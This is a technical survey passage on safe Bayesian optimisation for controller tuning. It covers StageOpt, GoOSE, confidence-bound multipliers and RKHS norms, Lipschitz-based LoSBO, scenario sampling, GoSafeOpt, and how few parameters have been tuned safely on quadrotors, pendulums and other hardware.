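### Expanding first and optimising afterwards

Stenger and colleagues describe the main challenge of safe Bayesian optimisation as finding safe settings while balancing expansion of the safe set against optimisation. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that early in a search, SafeOpt's most uncertain candidate is nearly always at the edge of the safe set, so it begins with almost pure exploration. Later it alternates between expansion and optimisation, but it still chooses among potential maximisers by uncertainty rather than predicted performance.

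StageOpt, introduced by Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, splits the search into two stages. The first stage tests only expanders, each time choosing the one with the widest interval on any safety function. It ends when those intervals are narrower than $\epsilon$ or when a fixed budget runs out. The second stage runs an ordinary optimiser inside the certified set, typically one that tests the setting with the highest upper bound. Sui and colleagues had found in 2015 that a search using this rule from the start can get stuck, but in StageOpt the safe set has already grown before the second stage begins.

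The split also means StageOpt never compares a confidence interval for performance with one for safety, so the engineer doesn't have to put the two on a common scale. In a clinical trial, for example, doctors could use the first stage to test only whether a treatment is comfortable.

StageOpt saves trials in the optimisation stage, where the bound doesn't contain the size of the reachable set. The bound for expansion still includes that size as a factor, as SafeOpt's does. Expansion may take more trials than necessary, because StageOpt is designed to map the whole reachable region before it starts to optimise.

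The synthetic tests had two parameters, on a 25 × 25 grid. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues drew 30 combinations of performance and safety functions for each scenario and ran StageOpt and SafeOpt for 100 trials from each of ten safe seeds. StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner, although the difference was small with a single safety function. They also tried a constrained method based on expected improvement. They limited its failure probability to 0.1 per cent per trial to match the other methods' guarantee over a whole run, and this made it too cautious to find the optimum.

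A clinical study used StageOpt to choose electrical stimulation patterns for the spinal cord of a tetraplegic patient who was relearning to grip. The study took 564 trials over ten weeks. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that the search had reached the whole safe region, so expansion took more than half of the trials. After about 400, the search's patterns outperformed the physicians' best choice. None of the patterns tested was unsafe. The study had no comparison method, and the model assumed that the patient's responses didn't change over the ten weeks, so recovery may explain some of the improvement.

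StageOpt chose from a finite collection of patterns for the 32-channel electrode, so this was not a search over 32 continuous parameters. In a related test on data from rats with spinal injuries, Sui and colleagues described each of 126 electrode configurations with four numbers, the positions of the cathode and anode. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable configurations within 300 trials.

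The same 2015 paper includes a test with 20 dimensions, and the covering argument doesn't apply to it. SafeOpt had to recommend films without suggesting any that the user would rate below average. The test modelled a user's rating as a weighted sum of 20 numbers describing the film. In a linear model like this, the correlation between two films doesn't fade with distance, so one rating provides information about films across the whole space. SafeOpt only very rarely made an unsafe recommendation. Covering takes exponentially many trials when a search combines many dimensions with a short length scale, and a search over 20 controller gains can rarely rely on a linear model.

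### Expanding only towards a goal

A safe search wastes trials if it enlarges the safe set in places where the optimum can't be. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls SafeOpt's expansion "undirected" for this reason. The waste should grow with the number of parameters, because a larger share of the safe set lies near its edge. If the safe set is a ball, the outer tenth of its radius contains 19 per cent of the volume with two parameters and 65 per cent with ten.

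Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, let an ordinary optimiser decide where expansion is worthwhile. Their method is GoOSE, the relative of SafeOpt that later researchers combined with swarm search. It keeps two sets. The *pessimistic* safe set contains the settings that the lower bounds certify. The *optimistic* safe set contains every setting that the search might still be able to certify if the function turned out as well as the upper bounds allow. The search then repeats these steps:

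1. An ordinary optimiser proposes the setting it would most like to test, chosen from the optimistic set.
2. If the proposal is in the pessimistic set, the engineer tests it.
3. If not, GoOSE picks a target, an uncertified setting on a promising route to the proposal. It then tests the most uncertain safe setting that could certify the target.
4. GoOSE repeats step 3 until it has certified the proposal or ruled it out. A proposal that it rules out leaves the optimistic set, and the optimiser makes another one.

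GoOSE also applies the certification step repeatedly after each trial. If the existing bounds certify ten settings one after another, it adds all ten at once. An earlier method by the same group added one per round.

GoOSE expands the certified region only when the optimiser proposes a setting outside it. If the best setting is already inside and the model's predictions are precise enough to show this, GoOSE doesn't use trials on the rest of the boundary. The worst case is no better, because the optimiser might propose settings in every part of the space in turn. Turchetta and colleagues proved that their bound holds for any way of choosing targets, but it still depends on the size of the reachable set.

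In tests on random functions, GoOSE reduced its average regret faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The first test had one parameter with 200 possible values, and the second had two parameters on a 25 × 25 grid. The advantage was larger with two parameters, which Turchetta and colleagues attribute to the boundary having more irrelevant points. That fits the geometric argument, but they tested at most two parameters, so the results are weak evidence about ten.

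The other tests involved finding a safe path across a map, so the goal was known in advance. On simulated maps, an older method with no goal needed 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. On terrain models of Mars, where a rover had to avoid steep slopes, GoOSE found its first path with 30 per cent as many measurements as the older method. These maps had up to 150 tiles on each side, but were also two-dimensional.

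Later work has developed directed expansion further in robot navigation. Prajapat and colleagues combine it with planning for a car model that must drive to each measurement point and be able to return to safety. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) also keeps pessimistic and optimistic sets, for robots whose movements are partly random. Both methods explore a robot's possible states rather than its controller settings.

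The location of the goal is not known in advance when tuning a controller. In the worked example, the model gives every setting far from the trials the same upper bound, 2. An optimiser that follows upper bounds therefore cannot distinguish between remote corners, and a cube with ten parameters has 1,024 corners. GoOSE can reach any one of them by a fairly short path if a safe route exists, but it may have to visit many before the optimiser stops proposing new ones. Directed expansion reduces the number of trials per goal, but the number of goals depends on how much of the function the model can rule out using distant trials.

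## What happens to the confidence bounds as parameters are added?

The trial counts so far assume $\beta = 2$, but the safety theorem requires a larger $\beta$, which grows with the number of parameters. This widens every confidence interval and shrinks the region that each trial certifies as safe, so a search with a rigorous guarantee needs even more trials than the covering argument suggests.

### The rigorous multiplier

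Fiedler and colleagues recommend a formula that follows from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. In terms of the maximum information gain, it reads

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_t + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}.$$

With this multiplier, the true function lies inside its interval at every setting and in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

- $B$ is an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm. It covers how far the function could stray between tested settings, and it would be needed even if measurements were perfect.
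- $R$ limits the size of the noise. For Gaussian noise it is the standard deviation. $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the engineer enters into the model, so the factor $R/\sqrt{\lambda}$ is 1 if the two agree.
- $\gamma_t$ is the largest value of $\tfrac12 \ln\det(I + K_t/\lambda)$ for any choice of $t$ settings, where $K_t$ holds the kernel values between them. It is large when the settings are nearly uncorrelated, because each trial then reveals something new.
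- $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. It has little effect on the result: reducing it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises $\ln(1/\delta)$ only from 4.6 to 6.9.

During a search, the program can replace $\gamma_t$ with the value of $\tfrac12 \ln\det(I + K_t/\lambda)$ for the settings it has tested. Real-β-SafeOpt, named by Fiedler's group, is SafeOpt with the resulting computable multiplier, and it still requires $B$.

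### How fast the information gain grows

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Krause and colleagues, 2010) showed that $\gamma_T$ grows no faster than order $(\ln T)^{d+1}$ for the squared exponential kernel. For Matérn kernels, *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2021) proved a rate of $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\nu$ is the kernel's smoothness parameter. The rate is slower for additive kernels, which treat the function as a sum of parts that each depend on few parameters. These rates leave out constant factors that depend on $d$ and the length scale, so they give only a rough idea of the problem's scale.

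At $T = 100$, the rate for the squared exponential kernel, $(\ln T)^{d+1}$, is 98 for two parameters, 450 for three and $2 \times 10^7$ for ten. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, each trial adds at most $\tfrac12\ln(1+100) = 2.3$ to the information gain, so $\gamma_{100}$ can't exceed 231. If the constant in the rate is taken as 1, the rate is therefore too loose to be informative at 100 trials with three or more parameters. With ten parameters, it would drop below the simple limit of $2.3T$ only after more than $10^{17}$ trials.

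The simple limit also restricts how much $\gamma$ can increase $\beta$ in a short search. In the worked example's unit cube, with a length scale of 0.2 and ten parameters, 100 randomly placed settings come very close to the limit because almost no two of them are correlated. The second term of $\beta$ is then 21.7 for $\delta = 0.01$. With two parameters, a rough numerical estimate of $\gamma_{100}$ is 70, which makes the term about 12, so going from two parameters to ten less than doubles it.

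The growth of $\gamma$ matters more for the theorems about how long a search takes. The classical bound on total regret over $T$ trials is of order $\sqrt{T}\,\gamma_T$, which is informative only if it grows more slowly than $T$. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$, the exponent of $T$ in this bound is $\tfrac12 + d/(5+d)$, which reaches 1 at five parameters. The same condition applies to Prajapat and colleagues' bound on the number of safe trials, $n\epsilon^2 \le C\beta_n^2\gamma_n$. Since $\beta^2$ contains a term proportional to $\gamma$, the right-hand side grows like $\gamma^2$. If $d$ is $2\nu$ or more, the known rate for $\gamma$ allows the right-hand side to grow at least as fast as $n$, so the inequality may never limit $n$. For $\nu = 3/2$, the kernel Berkenkamp and colleagues used on the quadrotor, the bound is informative for at most two parameters.

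Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) removed this restriction for ordinary Bayesian optimisation in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*. They made $\lambda$ larger for longer searches, which slows the growth of the information gain. Their regret bound for Matérn kernels grows more slowly than $T$ for any number of parameters. But with $\nu = 5/2$ and ten parameters, the bound is of order $T^{0.9}$, so halving the bound on average regret takes about 1,000 times as many trials.

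This analysis doesn't narrow the intervals that a safe search needs. Its confidence bound had already been derived by Abbasi-Yadkori, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, so it still contains $B$. A larger $\lambda$ also gives each measurement less weight in the model. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, the safety threshold is 0, and a trial at the seed returns its true score of 1. The model's mean there is only 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. A function that scores 1 anywhere has an RKHS norm of at least 1, so $\beta$ is at least 1 and the lower bound is negative, which means the trial doesn't certify even the seed as safe.

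### How fast the RKHS norm grows

The norm has no upper limit like the one on $\gamma_{100}$. In the worked example, neighbouring corners of the cube are five length scales apart, so the model treats their scores as nearly independent. Any function that differs from the prior mean by one prior standard deviation at every corner therefore has a squared norm of at least about 1 for each of the $2^d$ corners, which makes its norm at least about $2^{d/2}$. Even a simple function can meet this condition, such as one that stays close to 1 across the whole cube when the prior mean is 0.

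The table shows how such a norm affects the search. The safe radius is calculated for a noise-free measurement one prior standard deviation above the threshold, with $\beta$ equal to the norm alone, so the true radius is smaller. The last column gives the number of times the engineer would have to test the seed, with a score of 1 each time, before the model could certify any other setting. It uses the full formula with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.01$.

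| Parameters | RKHS norm (at least) | Safe radius (at most) | Trials at the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.094 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.049 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.025 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.012 | 4 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.006 | 14 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 0.0002 | 10,600 |

With two parameters, the norm alone accounts for all of the customary $\beta$ of 2. With ten parameters, the smaller radius raises the covering count from 7 billion trials to about $4 \times 10^{21}$. A longer length scale would lower the norm but could produce false certificates.

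The norm also depends on settings the search will never test. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* illustrates this with a system whose state is multiplied by a number $a$ at each step. With $a = 0.9999$ the state slowly dies away, and with $a = 1.0001$ it grows without limit. A tiny change in $a$ changes the score enormously at the edge of the unsafe region. Even the correct norm for the whole space can therefore make the confidence bounds far too wide inside the safe region.

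### What a fixed multiplier does

Stenger and colleagues confirm that most applications use a constant $\beta$, such as 2 or 3, and note that this can still produce usefully cautious behaviour, though without the theoretical guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests that a fixed value may be common partly because the first rigorous formula for $\beta$ had large numerical constants and its better-known successor was hard to compute. Many applications also fix the kernel settings in advance, most often choosing a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$ and short length scales.

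Fiedler and colleagues tested the habit of setting confidence bounds at two standard deviations from the mean. They generated 100 random functions of one parameter, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked whether the function stayed within the bounds everywhere. On average, it left the bounds in 27 per cent of data sets. This failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so a number of standard deviations that works for one function can fail badly for another.

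An interval can be wrong without causing an accident, because the search may never test a setting where the error matters. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran the search itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, starting from two safe settings. They compared SafeOpt at $\beta = 2$ with Real-β-SafeOpt, which they gave a norm bound that was too low, correct or too high. Their own alternative, LoSBO, doesn't use the norm.

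| Method | Runs that never started (%) | Runs with a violation (%) | Violations on the worst function (%) | Final performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.9 | 4.0 | 28.6 | 88.8 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ | 3.2 | 0.9 | 13.4 | 88.8 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.4 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B = 20$ | 68.3 | 0 | 0 | 76.7 |
| LoSBO | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 90.9 |

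The failure probability for Real-β-SafeOpt was set to 1 per cent, but the failure rate on the worst function was 13.4 per cent. The rigorous bound works when $B$ is correct, but almost a third of the runs never get started, even with one parameter. If an engineer doubles $B$ to be careful, two thirds never get started.

Choosing $B$ within these limits is hard. Fiedler's group argues that nobody can say what a "very conservative" norm would be for a real machine. The engineer can't find a good value by trial and error, because a safe search has to be safe from its first trial. Adding parameters makes the choice harder. In the cube example, the norm is sixteen times larger with ten parameters than with two, so experience with a small controller gives little guidance for a larger one.

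### Certifying with a slope limit

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, keeps the Gaussian process for choosing trials but not for certifying them. If a trial at $x_t$ returns $y_t$, a setting $x$ is safe when

$$y_t - E - L\|x - x_t\| \ge h,$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and $E$ is a limit on the size of the noise. If both limits are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The engineer can change $\beta$ or the kernel during the search without endangering the machine, because they now affect only which safe setting the search tries next.

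In exchange, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's proof that it reaches the safely reachable optimum. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore on some functions, although they found none in their experiments. Each certificate also relies on a single measurement, so the search can't average out noise by repeating a trial and has to subtract the full $E$ every time. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so strictly speaking the safety guarantee doesn't cover it.

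Adding parameters raises a Lipschitz constant much less than an RKHS norm. A function that equals 1 everywhere has a Lipschitz constant of zero, while its norm in the worked example would have to be at least about 32 with ten parameters. The Lipschitz constant does grow for functions that vary in every direction. For a random function from the example's model, the typical slope in the steepest direction is about $\sqrt{d}/\ell$, which rises from 7 with two parameters to 16 with ten. A noise-free measurement of 1 would then certify a radius of at most 0.14 with two parameters and 0.06 with ten. The radius would be smaller in practice, because $L$ must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the space.

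Engineers still have to find $L$. Fiedler's group suggests using physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and rules out estimating it on the machine because the measurements would themselves have to be safe. Stenger and colleagues caution that finding an upper bound isn't trivial and suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. Like the norm, a single Lipschitz constant for the whole space has to allow for steep changes near instability.

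LoSBO needs a grid because it keeps SafeOpt's expanders and maximisers. The grid-free version, LoS-GP-UCB, drops both and uses local search from many starting points. The Lipschitz test makes this simple because the safe set is a union of balls, one around each tested setting that scored high enough, plus the seed. LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball separately for the highest upper bound.

On functions of one parameter, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Its simpler selection rule, which got stuck in some of Sui and colleagues' experiments, therefore reduced performance only slightly here. Fiedler and colleagues then ran LoS-GP-UCB on standard test functions with two and six parameters and on a ten-parameter function, $f(x) = \exp(-4\|x\|^2)$, with 100 trials per run, and compared it only with random search.

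The ten-parameter test is easier than its dimension suggests. The function is a single smooth hill, and its steepest slope is 1.7 however many parameters it has. The search started where the score was 0.4, less than half a unit from the peak. The group also found the Lipschitz constants by evaluating the functions on a fine grid, which is impossible on a real machine. The result shows that the program can handle ten parameters without a grid. It does not show that an engineer could supply a useful $L$ for ten gains. A later application to a car's steering controller is closer to that problem.

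### Estimating the norm from data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* keeps the norm and estimates it during the search. After each trial, the program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far to within the noise, and calculates their norms. It discards as many of the largest norms as the statistical theory allows and takes the largest remaining one as $B$. A neural network trained on artificial functions gives a second estimate, and the program uses the higher of the two. The network adds caution, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it. As trials accumulate, the measurements constrain the random functions more and the estimate gets tighter.

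In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm twice. With the paper's settings, the theorem guarantees, with 99 per cent confidence, at least an 89 per cent probability that the whole search is safe. This is weaker than the 99 per cent that Fiedler's group required of Real-β-SafeOpt.

The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the random functions' norms. The paper acknowledges that this is a prior belief about the function, because nobody can sample from the distribution that produced it. The assumption looks less plausible as parameters are added. Over the whole space, each random function is a sum of about 500 kernel bumps with random heights between −1 and 1, however many parameters there are. With many parameters the bumps hardly overlap, so the norm is around 13. With eight parameters,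 by the corner argument, a function that stays one prior standard deviation from the prior mean needs a norm of at least 16.

The method's other idea, local cubes, reduces this problem. The program places several cubes of increasing size around every tested setting, and gives each cube its own norm estimate and grid. Local norms are often smaller, because a function has less room to vary in a small cube and the steep region near instability may lie outside it. Smaller norms give narrower intervals. The grid can also be finer. Ten points per axis are 0.011 apart in a cube of width 0.1, compared with 0.111 in the unit cube. But the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so eight parameters at ten points per axis need 100 million points per cube.

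In six simulated control tasks with one to eight parameters, the method improved the reward every time without violating a constraint. The tasks included the six- and eight-parameter robots on which SafeOpt had barely explored. Eight parameters is an advance in simulation, but the search started from a good solution because it only corrected controllers that were already trained. The hardware test had two parameters, both gains of a controller that balances a Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. The search improved them over 30 trials, all of which were safe.

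### Sampling the noise or the whole function

Two other methods use the *scenario approach*, a technique from control theory that draws random examples of an uncertain quantity and chooses a bound that covers all of them. The theory gives an upper limit on the probability that a new example falls outside the bound.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) applies scenario programming to measurement noise. Most safe methods assume that noise has light tails and is the same size at every setting, but both assumptions often fail on real machines. In this method, the engineer supplies a noise model to sample from, and the largest sampled errors replace the noise term in $\beta$. The paper tests the method on synthetic examples and a simulated robot arm.

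The new noise term doesn't contain $\gamma$ or the number of parameters, but it grows with the square root of the number of trials. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, $\lambda = 0.01$ and sampled bounds of about three standard deviations, it would be about 30 after 100 trials, compared with at most 21.7 from Abbasi-Yadkori's formula. The method covers more kinds of noise, but its interval is wider. It still requires a known RKHS norm, which is the part of $\beta$ that grows fastest as parameters are added.

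An engineer can avoid the norm altogether by treating the unknown function as a random draw from a known model. Under this assumption, Srinivas and colleagues proved that the multiplier for a finite grid of $|D|$ settings can be

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\delta}}.$$

At trial 100, with $\delta = 0.01$ and ten grid points per axis, this is 6.2 for two parameters and 8.6 for ten. The number of grid points grows exponentially, but $\beta$ grows slowly because it depends only on the logarithm of that number. The guarantee requires the stronger assumption that the function is drawn at random from the model, so it allows failure on some individual functions. It also depends on having the right kernel.

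*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to any random model from which a computer can draw functions. The method draws many functions that fit the measurements and uses their highest and lowest values at each setting as the confidence bounds. The model need not be Gaussian and can include sudden jumps, which ordinary kernels represent poorly. The theorem requires only that the true function and the sampled ones are independent draws from the same distribution.

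Sampling takes a lot of computation on a large grid. In an example with one parameter and 1,000 grid points, the standard rule required 21,338 sampled functions to keep the chance of the true function leaving the bounds below 10 per cent. A refined rule counts how many of the sampled functions touch the bounds, and draws new functions in each round. It needed 1,877 functions in total, and the last 674 set the final bounds. For Gaussian scores, the highest of 674 draws lies about three standard deviations above the mean, so these bounds are close to the customary $\beta = 3$.

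The standard rule needs roughly 20 functions per grid point at this failure probability. A million-point grid would take about 20 million functions, each evaluated at a million points. The refined rule can greatly reduce the number of functions, but the program still has to evaluate each one over the whole grid. Tokmak and colleagues leave scaling to future work, and their largest test had two parameters.

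That test also used a Furuta pendulum, with limits on the angles of the arm and the pendulum. The search improved the controller over 20 trials without breaking either limit. But its guarantee applies to one trial at a time and allows a 10 per cent chance of failure in each. Over 20 trials these chances add up to more than 100 per cent, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the run as a whole. Limiting the total to 1 per cent over 100 trials would require a limit of 0.01 per cent per trial, and the standard rule would need about 1,000 times as many functions.

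## How many parameters have been tuned safely on real machines?

Nearly all Bayesian optimisation on real machines has tuned fewer than ten parameters, with or without safety constraints. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies in control and robotics, published up to 2025, that ran their trials on hardware, and the vast majority stayed below ten. Papers on high-dimensional Bayesian optimisation typically tune more than a hundred parameters, but in simulation.

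The review doesn't establish that safety keeps the number of parameters low. Only 16 of the 110 studies used safe exploration, while 57 used ordinary Bayesian optimisation with no constraints or other extensions. Ordinary searches also tune few parameters, partly because classical controllers have few gains. And researchers tend to publish searches that worked, so we can't tell from the review how many larger ones failed.

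Six of the 16 safe studies used laboratory demonstrators, such as quadrotors and pendulums, and five used industrial machines, such as motor drives. Of the other five, two used legged robots, and the rest used a gripper, a racing car and a hockey-playing robot. This list is incomplete and leaves out a well-known experiment on a robot arm. It also classes the quadrotor flights of Duivenvoorden and colleagues as constrained search, not safe search.

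### The largest studies

Stenger and colleagues name a 2021 publication by Lukas Fröhlich's group as the largest hardware study they know of, but don't say how many parameters it tuned. Two publications fit. One is about autonomous racing. The other, more likely one is *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search* (Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske, 2020), which appeared at a conference the following year. Its hardware experiment used a neural network to control a Furuta pendulum. The network first learned in simulation to imitate a working controller, and the search then adjusted only the weights of the network's last layer on the real machine.

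The networks in the paper's simulated tests had 64 units feeding the last layer, plus a constant term, which gives 65 weights per motor. A Furuta pendulum has one motor, so the search tuned 65 parameters if the hardware network was the same size. The paper's 112-parameter task was a simulation.

The claim is therefore consistent with the particle accelerator experiment, in which Kirschner and colleagues tuned up to 40 parameters while keeping the beam's pulse energy above a lower limit. The pendulum search was probably larger, but it wasn't a safe search, because the pendulum could tip over, which ended the trial early with a low score. Forty parameters is far more than in the other safe hardware searches reported here, and only one accelerator run tuned that many. Accelerator trials are also unusually fast, with 600 taking about 15 minutes.

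### Experiments on quadrotors and pendulums

Most of the detailed evidence comes from tuning two parameters on small machines. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains of a quadrotor's position controller, and the search ran without human intervention. Several later methods were tested on the Furuta pendulum. A standard controller for this pendulum computes the motor command as a weighted sum of the arm angle, the pendulum angle and their two velocities, with four gains as the weights. *PACSBO* (2024), which estimates the RKHS norm during the search instead of requiring the engineer to supply it, tuned only the two gains on the angles.

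| Machine | Study | Parameters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, sideways step | Berkenkamp and colleagues | 2 | Safe tuning without human intervention |
| Quadrotor, circle | Duivenvoorden and colleagues | 2 | 187 flights; cost down 83.5%; several constraint violations, no crash |
| Quadrotor, circle with height change | Duivenvoorden and colleagues | 4 | 100 flights; cost down 49.7%; search had not converged |
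| Furuta pendulum | *PACSBO* | 2 | 15 trials; no failures |
| Furuta pendulum | *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* | 2 | 30 trials, all safe; better performance |
| Furuta pendulum | Tokmak and colleagues | 2 | 20 trials, all within limits; much less oscillation |
| Free-electron laser | Kirschner and colleagues | 5 to 40 | Pulse energy stayed above its limit |

The three pendulum searches ran 65 trials in total without a failure. This is encouraging but weak evidence for a guarantee of 99 per cent safety over a whole run. Even if each trial had a 4.5 per cent chance of failing, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 65 trials. The searches also used different methods, so each method was tested in fewer than 65 trials.

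### Legged robots and cars

Researchers have also run safe searches on larger machines. According to a review by Stenger and colleagues, Widmer and colleagues (2023) used a safe search to tune a legged robot's model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion with a model of the robot. Menn and colleagues (2024) applied the Lipschitz method to the controller that keeps a car on its path. The review cites this work as evidence that automatic tuning can reduce the time and expertise needed to adapt a controller to a new vehicle.

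These experiments extend safe search to machines where a failure would be costly, but not necessarily to more parameters, because a car's steering controller can have as few gains as a quadrotor's controller.

Safe search methods have also violated their constraints on hardware. Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) reported violations while tuning an autonomous racing car, and Stenger and colleagues attribute these to wrong settings in the Gaussian process. The violations in Duivenvoorden and colleagues' quadrotor search had a similar cause.

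In the worked example, a setting at the edge of the safe radius, 0.47 length scales from the trial, has a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe under the model. If the engineer enters a length scale twice as long as the true one, the search certifies settings up to 0.94 true length scales away, where the chance of an unsafe result is 20 per cent under the correct model.

This mistake becomes more likely as parameters are added. Gains often act on different scales, so the kernel needs a separate length scale for each. If an engineer had a 90 per cent chance of choosing each one short enough, independently of the others, the chance of getting all of them right would be 81 per cent with two parameters and 35 per cent with ten. Choosing very short length scales would reduce this risk but shrink the safe radius.

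### More joints and interacting gains

The number of gains rises quickly with the number of joints. A controller with one position gain and one damping gain per joint has 14 gains on a seven-joint arm and 24 on a four-legged robot with three joints per leg. If every motor on the arm also responds to the positions and velocities of the other joints, the controller has $7 \times 14 = 98$ gains. In the covering calculation, the minimum number of trials rises from 36 for two parameters to about $4 \times 10^{14}$ for 14.

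Describing a movement can take even more parameters. In Fröhlich and colleagues' simulated task with 112 parameters, a seven-joint arm had to throw a basketball into a hoop. Each joint had 15 parameters for the shape of its motion and one for its end position.

An engineer can't avoid this growth by finding a safe range for each gain separately, because gains interact. The quadrotor that has to fly one metre sideways is a simple example. In an idealised model, its sideways acceleration is $k_1$ times the remaining distance minus $k_2$ times its velocity. How far it overshoots the target depends on the damping ratio

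$$\zeta = \frac{k_2}{2\sqrt{k_1}},$$

and for $\zeta < 1$ the overshoot, as a fraction of the distance flown, is $\exp(-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2})$.

Suppose a wall leaves room for an overshoot of 20 centimetres, and the safe seed is $k_1 = 1$, $k_2 = 2$, which gives no overshoot. Raising $k_1$ to 4 alone or lowering $k_2$ to 1 alone causes an overshoot of 16 centimetres, which is safe. Making both changes causes an overshoot of 44 centimetres, so the aircraft hits the wall.

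Gains at different joints can interact in the same way, because moving an arm's shoulder also swings its forearm. With 14 gains, there are 91 pairs that could interact, compared with one pair for two gains. A model that allows for any interaction has to treat all 14 gains as a single 14-dimensional space.

### Operating conditions as extra dimensions

The best and safest gains can also depend on the conditions of a trial, such as the load a robot carries or the roughness of the ground. Researchers call a condition known before the trial starts a *context*. The usual method, described by Stenger and colleagues, adds each context variable to the Gaussian process as another input. Two gains and two context variables therefore need a four-dimensional model, although the search covers only the two gains.

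The review cites experiments that combined this method with safe exploration on a quadrotor, a rotational drive and Widmer's legged robot. At each trial, the program computes the safe set only for the current context, so context variables don't enlarge the grid, but they do increase the number of trials because a result from one context is weaker evidence in another.

The worked example can be extended to calculate this effect. Let $r$ be the distance between two settings, $c$ the change in context, and $\ell$ and $\ell_c$ the corresponding length scales. If the kernel multiplies a squared exponential term for the gains by one for the context, a noiseless trial that scores 1 certifies the new setting in the new context when

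$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^2} + \frac{c^2}{\ell_c^2} \le \ln 1.25 \approx 0.223.$$

If the context stays the same, the safe radius is still 0.47 length scales. If the context changes by 0.3 of its own length scale, the radius falls to 0.36. If it changes by more than 0.47, the trial no longer certifies even the gains it used as safe. A robot that suddenly picks up a heavy load may therefore need a new safe seed, or trials with gradually heavier loads in between.

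Certifying a single unchanged controller for all conditions takes at least 36 trials by the covering calculation when two context variables each span five length scales. Covering two gains in one fixed condition takes the same number.

### Reaching separate safe regions with GoSafe

The robot's state, such as its joint angles and velocities, can add dimensions. SafeOpt avoids modelling how safety depends on the state by starting every trial from the same state and treating the whole trial as one measurement. But this approach can't cross a strip of unsafe settings to reach a better safe region. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, found separate safe regions when tuning an impedance controller, which makes a robot arm respond to forces somewhat like a spring and damper.

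Baumann and colleagues introduced an earlier method, GoSafe, in 2021. It can reach separate safe regions by interrupting dangerous trials. GoSafe stores *backup policies*, which are controller settings known to keep the machine safe when it starts from particular states. It can then try a setting that the model hasn't certified as safe and switch to a backup before the machine breaks a constraint. If the trial finishes without a switch, the search has found a safe setting, possibly in a separate region.

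To build this collection, GoSafe has to learn which settings are safe from which states. It explores combinations of the two on a grid with one dimension for each state variable and each parameter. A Furuta pendulum with four state variables and two tunable gains needs a six-dimensional grid, which has a million points at ten per axis. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, so tuning two gains at the same resolution takes $10^{16}$ points. Sukhija and colleagues consider the method infeasible for all but the simplest systems, and cite an argument that anything above three dimensions is challenging.

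### How GoSafeOpt avoids the grid of states

GoSafeOpt gets its backup policies from trials that the search has to run anyway. It works as follows.

1. It runs SafeOpt from the safe seed. During each trial, it records every measured state together with the controller setting in use.
2. It keeps each of these pairs as a backup. The rest of the recorded trial was safe, so the same setting will be safe if the robot returns to that state, however it got there.
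3. Once the safe set has stopped growing and the remaining uncertainty is small, it tests the most uncertain setting outside the safe set.
4. It monitors the robot throughout this trial. It switches to a backup as soon as it can't guarantee the safety of all states that the robot might reach before the next measurement.
5. If no switch was necessary, it explores around the new setting with SafeOpt. Otherwise, it marks the setting as failed and tries another.

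A ten-second trial with 100 measurements per second adds 1,000 backups without extra experiments. The program does not use a grid of states, so this step works for an arm with 14 state variables as well as for a pendulum with four.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot's future motion depends only on its current state and controller, and that the engineer knows how far the state can change between measurements. The safety constraint must apply to the worst value reached during a trial, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. A limit on total energy use doesn't qualify, because a trial could exceed it even if the parts before and after the switch each stayed within it.

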